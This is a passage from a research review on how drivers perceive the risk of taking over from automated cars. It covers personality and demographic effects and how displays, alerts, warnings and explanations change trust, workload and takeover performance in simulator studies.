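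A second program could identify a student's group with 89% accuracy, which Avetisyan and colleagues treat as validation. But the program used the same information that had created the groups, so the result shows that the groups can be recovered from the data, not that a new driver's type can be predicted before they have used the car. The outcome throughout was also trust, and nobody rated the risk of a particular takeover. Believers did report being less afraid (0.20, compared with 0.43 for oscillators and 0.50 for disbelievers), but this was fear of automated vehicles in general.

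### Risk attitude, age and gender

Liang and colleagues found that risk attitude and driving style did little to predict the perceived risk of a takeover, and theirs are the only results here on that question. These characteristics were more useful for predicting how much time drivers wanted. Drivers who wanted more than the seven seconds they were given tended to be more reckless, less patient and more willing to take risks.

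This is surprising, since cautious people might be expected to ask for more time. Perhaps impatient drivers resented being rushed, or drivers who had made a few rough takeovers then described themselves as reckless. In either case, drivers can want more time without feeling at risk, so a carmaker can't infer one from the other.

Gender was the most important predictor of how much time drivers wanted, and men wanted more than women. Its importance was 0.18, about twice what it would be if all 12 inputs mattered equally. Older drivers also wanted more time. But neither age nor gender mattered much for predicting worry, and He's merging experiment included too few women to determine whether gender affects danger ratings.

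Age and gender had limited effects on takeover intention in Feng and colleagues' survey too. Drivers aged 20 or under were less willing than older groups to take control when they were upset or in another bad state. They averaged 2.46 out of 5, compared with 3.34 for drivers aged 31 to 40. The age groups did not differ significantly in bad weather or at difficult places on the road. Gender was related to takeover intention only when drivers were in a good mood, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.15).

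Findings on age and trust are mixed. Avetisyan and colleagues cite experiments in which older adults tended to trust automation too much, but also a survey in which 45% of people aged 60 or over had concerns about automated vehicles, compared with 26% of those aged 18 to 29. The simulator studies of personality can't be used to compare older and younger drivers, because their participants were students with average ages of 21 and 23.

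### Takeover experiments with drivers recruited by trait

Researchers at Delft University of Technology planned a more direct test, in which drivers with different personalities would take over from the same simulated Level 3 car. They had recruited more than 100 people by 2020, but the pandemic kept participants out of the laboratory. Two master's students who were to run parts of the project tested the set-up on themselves instead.

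Marfoglia (2020), in *The influence of take-over requests on driver workload*, took over in 64 scenarios that varied the time budget, traffic, road and task. Ebbers (2020), in *Does personality affect responses to auditory take-over requests?*, took over 81 times after spoken requests. Each thesis had only one participant, so neither can provide evidence about the effect of personality. The planned outcomes were workload for Marfoglia and takeover time and steering for Ebbers, not perceived risk.

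In *Big Five personality and ADS*, Heikoop, Adams and colleagues (2022) later described 85 drivers they had recruited and sorted by trait: 26 neurotic, 18 conscientious, 17 agreeable, 13 extravert and 11 open. Recruitment was still going on, and the abstract covers only the drivers' background and driving experience.

Putting each person in one group is convenient for recruitment but discards information. If the highest score decides the group, a driver who scores very high on neuroticism but even higher on conscientiousness is classed as conscientious, and may be more neurotic than some members of the neurotic group. Analysing everyone's scores on all five traits would avoid this and make better use of the data from the few drivers classed as open.

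Marfoglia sensibly recommends that the full experiment include both very easy and very hard takeovers. The easy ones would give drivers 10 or 15 seconds' notice on an empty, straight road, and the hard ones would give no notice, in traffic and on a curve. Nervous and calm drivers may respond alike when they have plenty of time and differ only under pressure, which an experiment with a single moderate takeover could miss.

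### Whether carmakers should adapt takeovers to personality

The best argument for personalised takeovers is that one warning can't suit all drivers. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, aggressive drivers took over faster but less steadily than cautious ones. A car could give cautious drivers earlier notice and help aggressive drivers keep the car stable. Li and colleagues propose different warnings for drivers likely to trust the car too much or too little. Traits also change slowly, so a car would need to measure them only once. If millions of people used the system, even a small improvement could prevent some crashes.

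A weak correlation is of very little use for predicting an individual's trust. If a car's software classified every driver with above-average neuroticism as having below-average trust, and every other driver as having above-average trust, it would be right about 56% of the time with a correlation of −0.20 and normally distributed scores, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even with the −0.40 from the Tesla study, it would be right only 63% of the time. These predictions are also only of trust or use, and how risky the driver would find a takeover would still have to be estimated from them.

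Takeover times also vary a lot for the same driver. Ebbers' own ranged from 1.80 to 5.23 seconds, although his personality presumably stayed the same. Liang and colleagues found that driver characteristics, including risk attitude and driving style, barely helped to predict takeover time. A car that gave some drivers less notice because of their profile would therefore often give them too little.

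Nordhoff and Lehtonen conclude that designing cars around customers' personalities may be ineffective because personality has such small effects, yet they advise manufacturers to develop cars and advertising that win the trust of neurotic people. The advice would make more sense if it applied to everyone. A car that gives earlier notice whenever it can would help nervous drivers without anyone having to identify them.

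Cars could personalise takeover requests without relying on drivers' traits. Liang proposes adapting the time budget to a prediction of how long the driver will need at that moment, though cars can't yet predict this reliably. A simpler option is to let owners choose earlier requests for planned events, such as motorway exits, while keeping a safe minimum for everyone. This would also avoid the risk that a carmaker profiling drivers gives reckless ones less notice because aggressive drivers take over quickly. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the more reckless drivers tended to want more time.

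## What the car tells the driver

A car's maker may advertise how reliable the automated system is. On the road, the car may display the vehicles it has detected, announce that it might soon need help, give a reason when it asks the driver to take over, or explain the request afterwards. This information could lower perceived risk by giving the driver more time or a better understanding of the situation, or raise it by drawing attention to a danger the driver hadn't noticed. Experiments have found effects on trust and on how people take over, but the few that measured perceived risk found no statistically significant change in it.

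### A reliability claim before the drive

A driver who believes the car rarely makes mistakes may feel safer in it. But the same belief could make a takeover request more alarming, because if the car almost never needs help, a request presumably means there is a serious problem.

In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues gave 64 drivers in China one of two briefings about a fictitious brand of automation. Drivers given the favourable briefing were told that the system had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of tests and ranked second in an independent comparison. The others were told that it had needed nine and ranked 14th. All the drivers then used the same simulated car and took over eight times at roadworks, at 40 or 100 km/h, by day or night, and with streetlights close together or far apart. Half of the drivers had held a licence for less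 than a year, and the rest for at least three years.

Participants rated perceived risk on a 27-statement questionnaire. Ratings were 0.08 standard deviations lower after the favourable briefing, a negligible difference (p = 0.713), but the true effect could plausibly range from a reduction of 0.50 to an increase of 0.34. Experienced drivers' ratings were 0.57 standard deviations lower than novices'. Experience mattered more here than in He's or Liang's experiments, perhaps because Sheng and colleagues deliberately recruited two very different groups. The experienced drivers were also about four years older on average.

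The questionnaire may not reflect how dangerous a particular takeover felt. The request always came 150 metres before the roadworks, which left drivers 13.5 seconds at 40 km/h and 5.4 seconds at 100 km/h, but speed had no significant effect on the ratings. About 73% of the variation came from stable differences between drivers, so the questionnaire seems to measure mainly what people think of the automation in general.

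Participants' experience also contradicted the briefings. Each of the eight drives lasted about three minutes before a request, so participants received eight requests in roughly 28 km. Someone who had read that the system needed help once every 500 km had good reason to stop believing it by the third drive. Ratings from the first takeover alone would be a better test of the briefing.

### A model of the decision to take over

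Sheng and colleagues also used the takeover times to fit a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. After the request, evidence that the driver must act accumulates until it reaches a threshold. Perceiving the signal and moving the hands or feet take additional time:

Takeover time = time to perceive and move + time for the evidence to reach the threshold

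If a driver needs 2 units of evidence and gathers 1 unit per second, the decision takes about 2 seconds. Perceiving and moving take another 0.3 seconds, so takeover time is 2.3 seconds. In this version of the model, the amount of evidence needed also falls over time, so a driver who is still unsure eventually acts on less.

The researchers decided in advance which part of the model each factor could affect. Speed, streetlights and daylight could change how fast evidence accumulated, driving experience could change the threshold, and the briefing could change the time drivers took to perceive and move. In the fitted model, that time was 0.34 seconds longer after the favourable briefing. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to drivers monitoring the car less closely when they think it is reliable.

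The explanation is plausible, but the model is weak evidence for it. The model could not have shown that the briefing affected the threshold instead, because the researchers had ruled this out in advance. If they coded the briefings as they did in the risk analysis, the model also implies that drivers who read the unfavourable briefing needed only 0.08 seconds to hear the tone and start moving, which is unrealistically fast. Its predictions for individual takeovers were off by only 0.076 seconds on average, surprisingly little given how much takeover times usually vary between people in the same situation.

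If the delay is real, a claim about reliability can slow drivers' responses without making the takeover feel less risky. A carmaker that measured only perceived risk would miss the delay.

### Displays of detected vehicles and hazards

A driver who can see that the car has detected a merging truck no longer has to wonder whether the car will respond. But a red symbol over the truck may make it look more threatening.

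A thesis by He includes a simulator test of four interfaces that tell the driver what the car has detected. In the test, 22 drivers supervised a Level 2 car on a motorway while other vehicles merged 5 or 25 metres in front of it. The car braked gently, braked hard or changed lanes. In all four interfaces, a screen in the centre console showed the surrounding traffic from above, with a message when the car detected a merging vehicle. Two interfaces showed only this information, and the other two also announced what the car was about to do. One interface in each pair added a tone and a voice, with phrases such as "we are slowing down". Each driver used all four interfaces and also drove without one.

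Trust was highest with the fullest interface, which combined both kinds of information with sound, and was significantly higher than with either interface that showed only the traffic. Perceived risk was lowest with the fullest interface too, but the interfaces' effect on it just missed significance (p = 0.050). The thesis still concludes that the fullest interface increased perceived safety, which is somewhat stronger than this result justifies. The gap and the car's manoeuvre affected the ratings far more than the interfaces did, and drivers still did not feel entirely safe in the most critical event.

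Braking hardly changed either. Eleven of the 22 drivers braked at least once without an interface, and between 10 and 13 did so with each of the four interfaces. All the braking happened when a vehicle merged 5 metres ahead and the car braked hard. Drivers looked at the screen more when it showed information, and generally looked at the road less.

A Level 3 driver, who may not have been watching the traffic, might benefit more from such a display. But the messages came four seconds before the other vehicle started to merge, on the assumption that the car would detect the other driver's intention from the indicator or a radio message. The car could not give that much notice of a sudden cut-in.

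In *The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver's Trust*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested hazard colours at a simulated junction, where a Level 2 car turned across the path of a motorcycle. One display showed only basic driving information and icons for other road users. Another coloured the icons on the dashboard green, orange or red as the time to collision fell. A third projected the same colours onto the driver's view of the road. Only eight drivers took part, and each experienced all three displays.

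Ratings of perceived risk did not differ significantly between displays (p = 0.708), and neither did ratings of trust. However, the perceived risk ratings also differed little between milder and more dangerous events, averaging 5.06 out of 7 when the time to collision stayed above two seconds and 5.19 when it dropped below one second. Yet drivers took over in 23% of the milder events and 52% of the more dangerous ones.

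The displays also affected behaviour. Drivers took over least often when the colours appeared on the road ahead, though the differences between displays were only just significant (p = 0.049). With that display, they spent 92% of their measured viewing time looking at the road, compared with 87% with the basic display and 72% with the coloured dashboard. It therefore seems to matter where the car shows a hazard, as well as whether it shows one.

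Hu and colleagues consider the smaller number of takeovers an improvement. In this experiment, the car always braked in time, so drivers were safe not taking over. In a real car that might fail to brake, a display that discourages drivers from intervening could be dangerous, even if it keeps their eyes on the road.

### An early alert

An early alert gives the driver time to put down a phone and look around before the takeover request. It also leaves the driver waiting for something to go wrong, which might make a nervous driver more anxious. If the car gives the alert whenever it is uncertain, some alerts won't lead to a request.

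Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, used an online simulation with 60 people to test an alert that communicated the car's uncertainty before a takeover request. Participants experienced requests with and without the alert, in different traffic and during different non-driving tasks. With the alert, they gave higher ratings to their preparedness, the notice they received and the effectiveness of the warning. They also understood the reason for the request better and found its timing more appropriate. The alert made switching from the other task only modestly easier.

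Trust, fatigue and stress had weaker effects when participants received the alert. Suppose that, without an alert, tired people rate their preparedness at 3 out of 7 and rested people rate theirs at 5. If the alert raises these ratings to 5 and 5.5, the difference between the groups shrinks from 2 points to 0.5. This would be valuable in a car because a good takeover would depend less on the driver's state.

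The alert also gave people more time, so the experiment cannot show whether the information about uncertainty was what helped. A plain beep at the same moment might have worked as well. The study was online and participants didn't have to steer, so those who felt prepared might not take over well in a real car. The main findings are about preparedness and understanding, but someone can feel well prepared for a takeover and still consider it dangerous.

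For planned events, the car can spread the request over several steps. In *When there is no rush to take over* (2026), 32 drivers in a simulator took over at motorway exits after either a single request or information followed by a warning and then a command. The messages used speech, moving images or both. With the sequence, drivers looked at the road sooner, took over sooner, trusted the automation more and reported less mental workload. Performance improved most among women and among drivers who did not begin to respond until the command.

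Drivers who responded late still benefited, apparently because they had used the earlier messages to prepare. A gradual request could plausibly also make a takeover feel less risky, because it removes the surprise. But motorway exits are not very threatening, and the result may not apply when a load falls from a truck and there is no time for a three-step request.

### The request itself

The most basic information a car can give the driver is that they need to act. Correa-Jullian and colleagues tested a tailgating Level 3 car with and without such a warning. When the vehicle ahead slowed and the time to collision fell below five seconds, the screen either displayed "Warning: Please Brake" or gave no warning. The warning raised trust. The experiment had 72 participants, but technical problems left only 50 for the analysis of trust.

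UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a project summary, reports that the probability of a collision was 6% with a warning and up to 52% without one. Warnings also increased the time to collision and made severe braking less likely. Heavy traffic raised mental workload, made steering less steady and often outweighed the benefits of the warning. More than 70% of participants reported high mental demand during takeovers.

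Over the session, participants' answers to 10 of 12 statements about automated driving changed significantly, mostly towards less trust. Before the drives, 58% agreed that the automation was safer than manual driving, but 24% did afterwards. The share who strongly agreed that they would let the car drive when they were tired fell from 22% to 6%, and the share who strongly trusted their own ability to resume control fell from 38% to 28%.

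This decline is little evidence of how warnings affect trust, because everyone had drives both with and without them. A better comparison would give one group a warning in every drive and another group none. Trust might fall in both groups, since even a driver who gets a warning learns that the car has started to tailgate.

The paper's abstract mentions perceived risk but reports results only for trust. Drivers who trusted the car more because of the warning did not necessarily feel safer. A driver who hasn't noticed the shrinking gap may feel no danger until the warning appears, so the warning could raise both trust and perceived risk.

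*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) examines when and where a takeover request should appear. In one experiment, 37 people in a simulator had 4, 8 or 12 seconds to take over after a request. Another experiment, with 29 people, compared a display in the driver's line of sight with a tablet beside the steering wheel. In both, participants typed text or searched for items on a screen before taking over on rural or urban roads. The researchers recorded eye movements, brain activity, reaction times and workload.

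Gomaa and colleagues recommend giving drivers more time and a display in the line of sight when there is no hazard and the surroundings are complex. When there is a hazard and the surroundings are simple, they suggest less time and the lower display. Carmakers should be wary of the advice on hazards, because a shorter time budget leaves less room for error, though it may produce a quicker response. There is also little reason to delay a warning about a hazard the car has already detected. The researchers focused on awareness and workload, so their recommendations might change if they also considered perceived risk.

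### The reason and the consequences

When the car gives a reason for the takeover, the driver doesn't have to search for one. A driver on an empty road who is told "lane markings missing" learns that nothing is about to hit the car, whereas one who is told "accident ahead" learns that there is a hazard. An accurate reason may therefore lower perceived risk in one takeover and raise it in another.

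In *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had 31 drivers with an average age of 22.6 approach an accident in a simulator. The drivers received a message seven seconds before they would reach the accident. The message either gave the accident as its reason or did not mention it, and it described either a gain ("slowing down = fewer collisions") or a loss ("not slowing down = more collisions"). Every driver received all four combinations.

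Drivers took over 0.88 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident. Whether the message used gain or loss wording made no significant difference to takeover time, but loss wording raised negative emotions by 0.52 points on a five-point scale. On a seven-point scale, drivers' opinions were 0.52 points more favourable for messages that mentioned the accident and 0.56 points less favourable for messages with loss wording.

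None of these ratings measures perceived risk. The emotion questions covered irritation and annoyance, which a driver might feel about a warning precisely because the road looks safe. The "threat appraisal" scale measured whether drivers felt that the message threatened their freedom to choose or tried to pressure them, and neither the reason nor the wording affected their scores.

A difference in braking may also explain the faster takeovers. According to the paper, when the message did not mention the accident, the experimenter secretly pressed the brake so that the car seemed to slow by itself. Drivers may have waited longer because the car was already braking. They also had no other task and no traffic around them, so they could probably see the accident for themselves. To isolate the effect of giving a reason, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with the same braking in every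 condition.

In *Consequence-Aware Takeovers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) told some drivers what would happen if they failed to take over. They randomly divided 32 people into groups with and without this information, and each person completed eight takeovers with different possible consequences. Drivers who were told the consequences kept a longer time to collision, swerved less sharply and strayed less from their path. They also reported that the takeovers demanded more attention, which raised their workload.

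Recordings of heart and muscle activity suggest that stress remained stable when people were given a description of a crash. Their perceived risk may still have increased, which would be good if the danger was real. The higher workload is more concerning because a driver in heavy traffic may have no attention to spare.

More information can also make drivers feel better informed than they are. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a request, and a version without any, in an online study of 225 people. Participants gave higher subjective ratings when they had the information, but abstract information did not improve their objective situation awareness. They preferred to receive the information only visually, whereas He's drivers also liked having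 sound. A driver who feels well informed but has missed the car in the next lane might change lanes with less hesitation than one who knows they need to check.

### An explanation afterwards

An explanation after the takeover comes too late to help with the manoeuvre, but it could affect how risky the next takeover feels. Suppose the car requests a takeover on a motorway that looks clear. If it later reports that low sun had blinded a camera, the driver may worry less about the next request in cloudy weather. If it reports that the camera fails from time to time, the driver may justifiably worry more.

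The explanation could also change how the driver remembers the takeover that has just ended. A driver frightened by a sudden request may rate the takeover as less dangerous after learning that there was no obstacle. Researchers should therefore ask for a rating before giving the explanation. They could then repeat the same takeover and compare the new ratings of drivers who had received an explanation with those of drivers who hadn't.

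A parked car would be a good place for longer explanations. The driver could read about the system's limits without having to watch traffic, and the information might still be useful weeks later.

### Effects on risk, trust, workload and takeovers

The table separates the outcomes of the experiments. A dash means that the main results do not cover that outcome.

| Information | People | Perceived risk | Trust | Workload | Taking over |
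| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable reliability briefing | 64 | No significant effect | – | – | Slower start in a fitted model |
| Traffic and manoeuvre displays | 22 | Just short of significant | Highest with fullest display | – | Little change in braking |
| Coloured hazard displays | 8 | No significant effect | No significant effect | Lower, judging by pupil size | Fewer takeovers with colours on the road |
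| Early uncertainty alert | 60 | – | Mattered less | – | Higher ratings of preparedness |
| Request in several steps | 32 | – | Higher | Lower | Faster |
| Warning instead of silence | 72 | – | Higher | High in heavy traffic | Fewer collisions |
| Mention of an accident | 31 | – | – | – | 0.88 seconds faster |
| Consequences of not taking over | 32 | – | – | Higher | Longer time to collision |

The three experiments that collected ratings of perceived risk do not rule out a modest effect of information. One had eight participants, and another used a questionnaire whose scores barely changed with the car's speed. The interface test in He's thesis is the most informative of the three, and its results are compatible with a small reduction in perceived risk. But its participants were supervising a Level 2 car, so we still know little about whether information makes a Level 3 takeover feel less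 risky.

Readers can't infer perceived risk from the other columns. A driver might take over faster because a clear message saved time or because the message was frightening. Workload is no better a guide, because information about consequences raised it while apparently making takeovers safer.

### Feeling safer or judging the danger better

Designers could use the information a car gives to make drivers feel safer or to help them judge the danger more accurately. These goals conflict when a driver is in danger without knowing it. In the tailgating experiment, the collision probability without a warning was as high as 52%, yet a driver who did not notice the shrinking gap would have felt safe. With a warning, the probability was 6%, though the warning presumably alarmed some drivers. A designer who aimed only to minimise perceived risk might therefore have left the warning out.

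It is reasonable to reassure drivers when a takeover is safe, since needless alarm can make them overreact or put them off the automation. Accurate information would provide this reassurance by showing them that there is plenty of time and that the next lane is empty. Reassurance becomes a problem when it is the same for every takeover.

Average ratings can hide this problem. Suppose drivers face two takeovers, one at a planned exit on an empty road and the other in front of a stopped truck with a car alongside. On a ten-point scale, appropriate ratings would be 2 and 8. The numbers below are invented:

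| Display | Planned exit | Stopped truck | Average rating | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Reassuring | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Informative | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The reassuring display lowers the average risk rating by two points, but drivers judge the danger no more accurately than before, and they now greatly underestimate the danger from the truck. The informative display leaves the average unchanged and removes the error. Researchers who compared only average ratings would therefore wrongly prefer the reassuring display.

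The interface test by He covered events of very different severity, so it could have detected an improvement of this kind. But there was no sign that the interfaces' effect on perceived risk depended on the gap or the car's manoeuvre. The small reduction in perceived risk with the fullest interface therefore looks more like general reassurance than better judgement. However, participants could already tell the events apart very well without help, which left little room for improvement. It would be better to test drivers who have just looked up from a screen.

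Measuring the accuracy of drivers' risk ratings requires a standard for how dangerous each takeover is, and neither time to collision nor the collision-avoidance-difficulty model works for every kind of takeover. Researchers could still test a display without an exact score by choosing pairs of takeovers in which one is clearly more dangerous and checking whether the display helps drivers rate that one higher.

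Accurate information also takes time to deliver. The tone and two spoken messages in He's fullest interface would last about 3.6 seconds if played one after another, about half of a seven-second time budget. In an urgent takeover, the car should probably give only the instruction and the location of the hazard, such as "Brake, truck ahead". It can explain the rest before the drive or after the danger passes.
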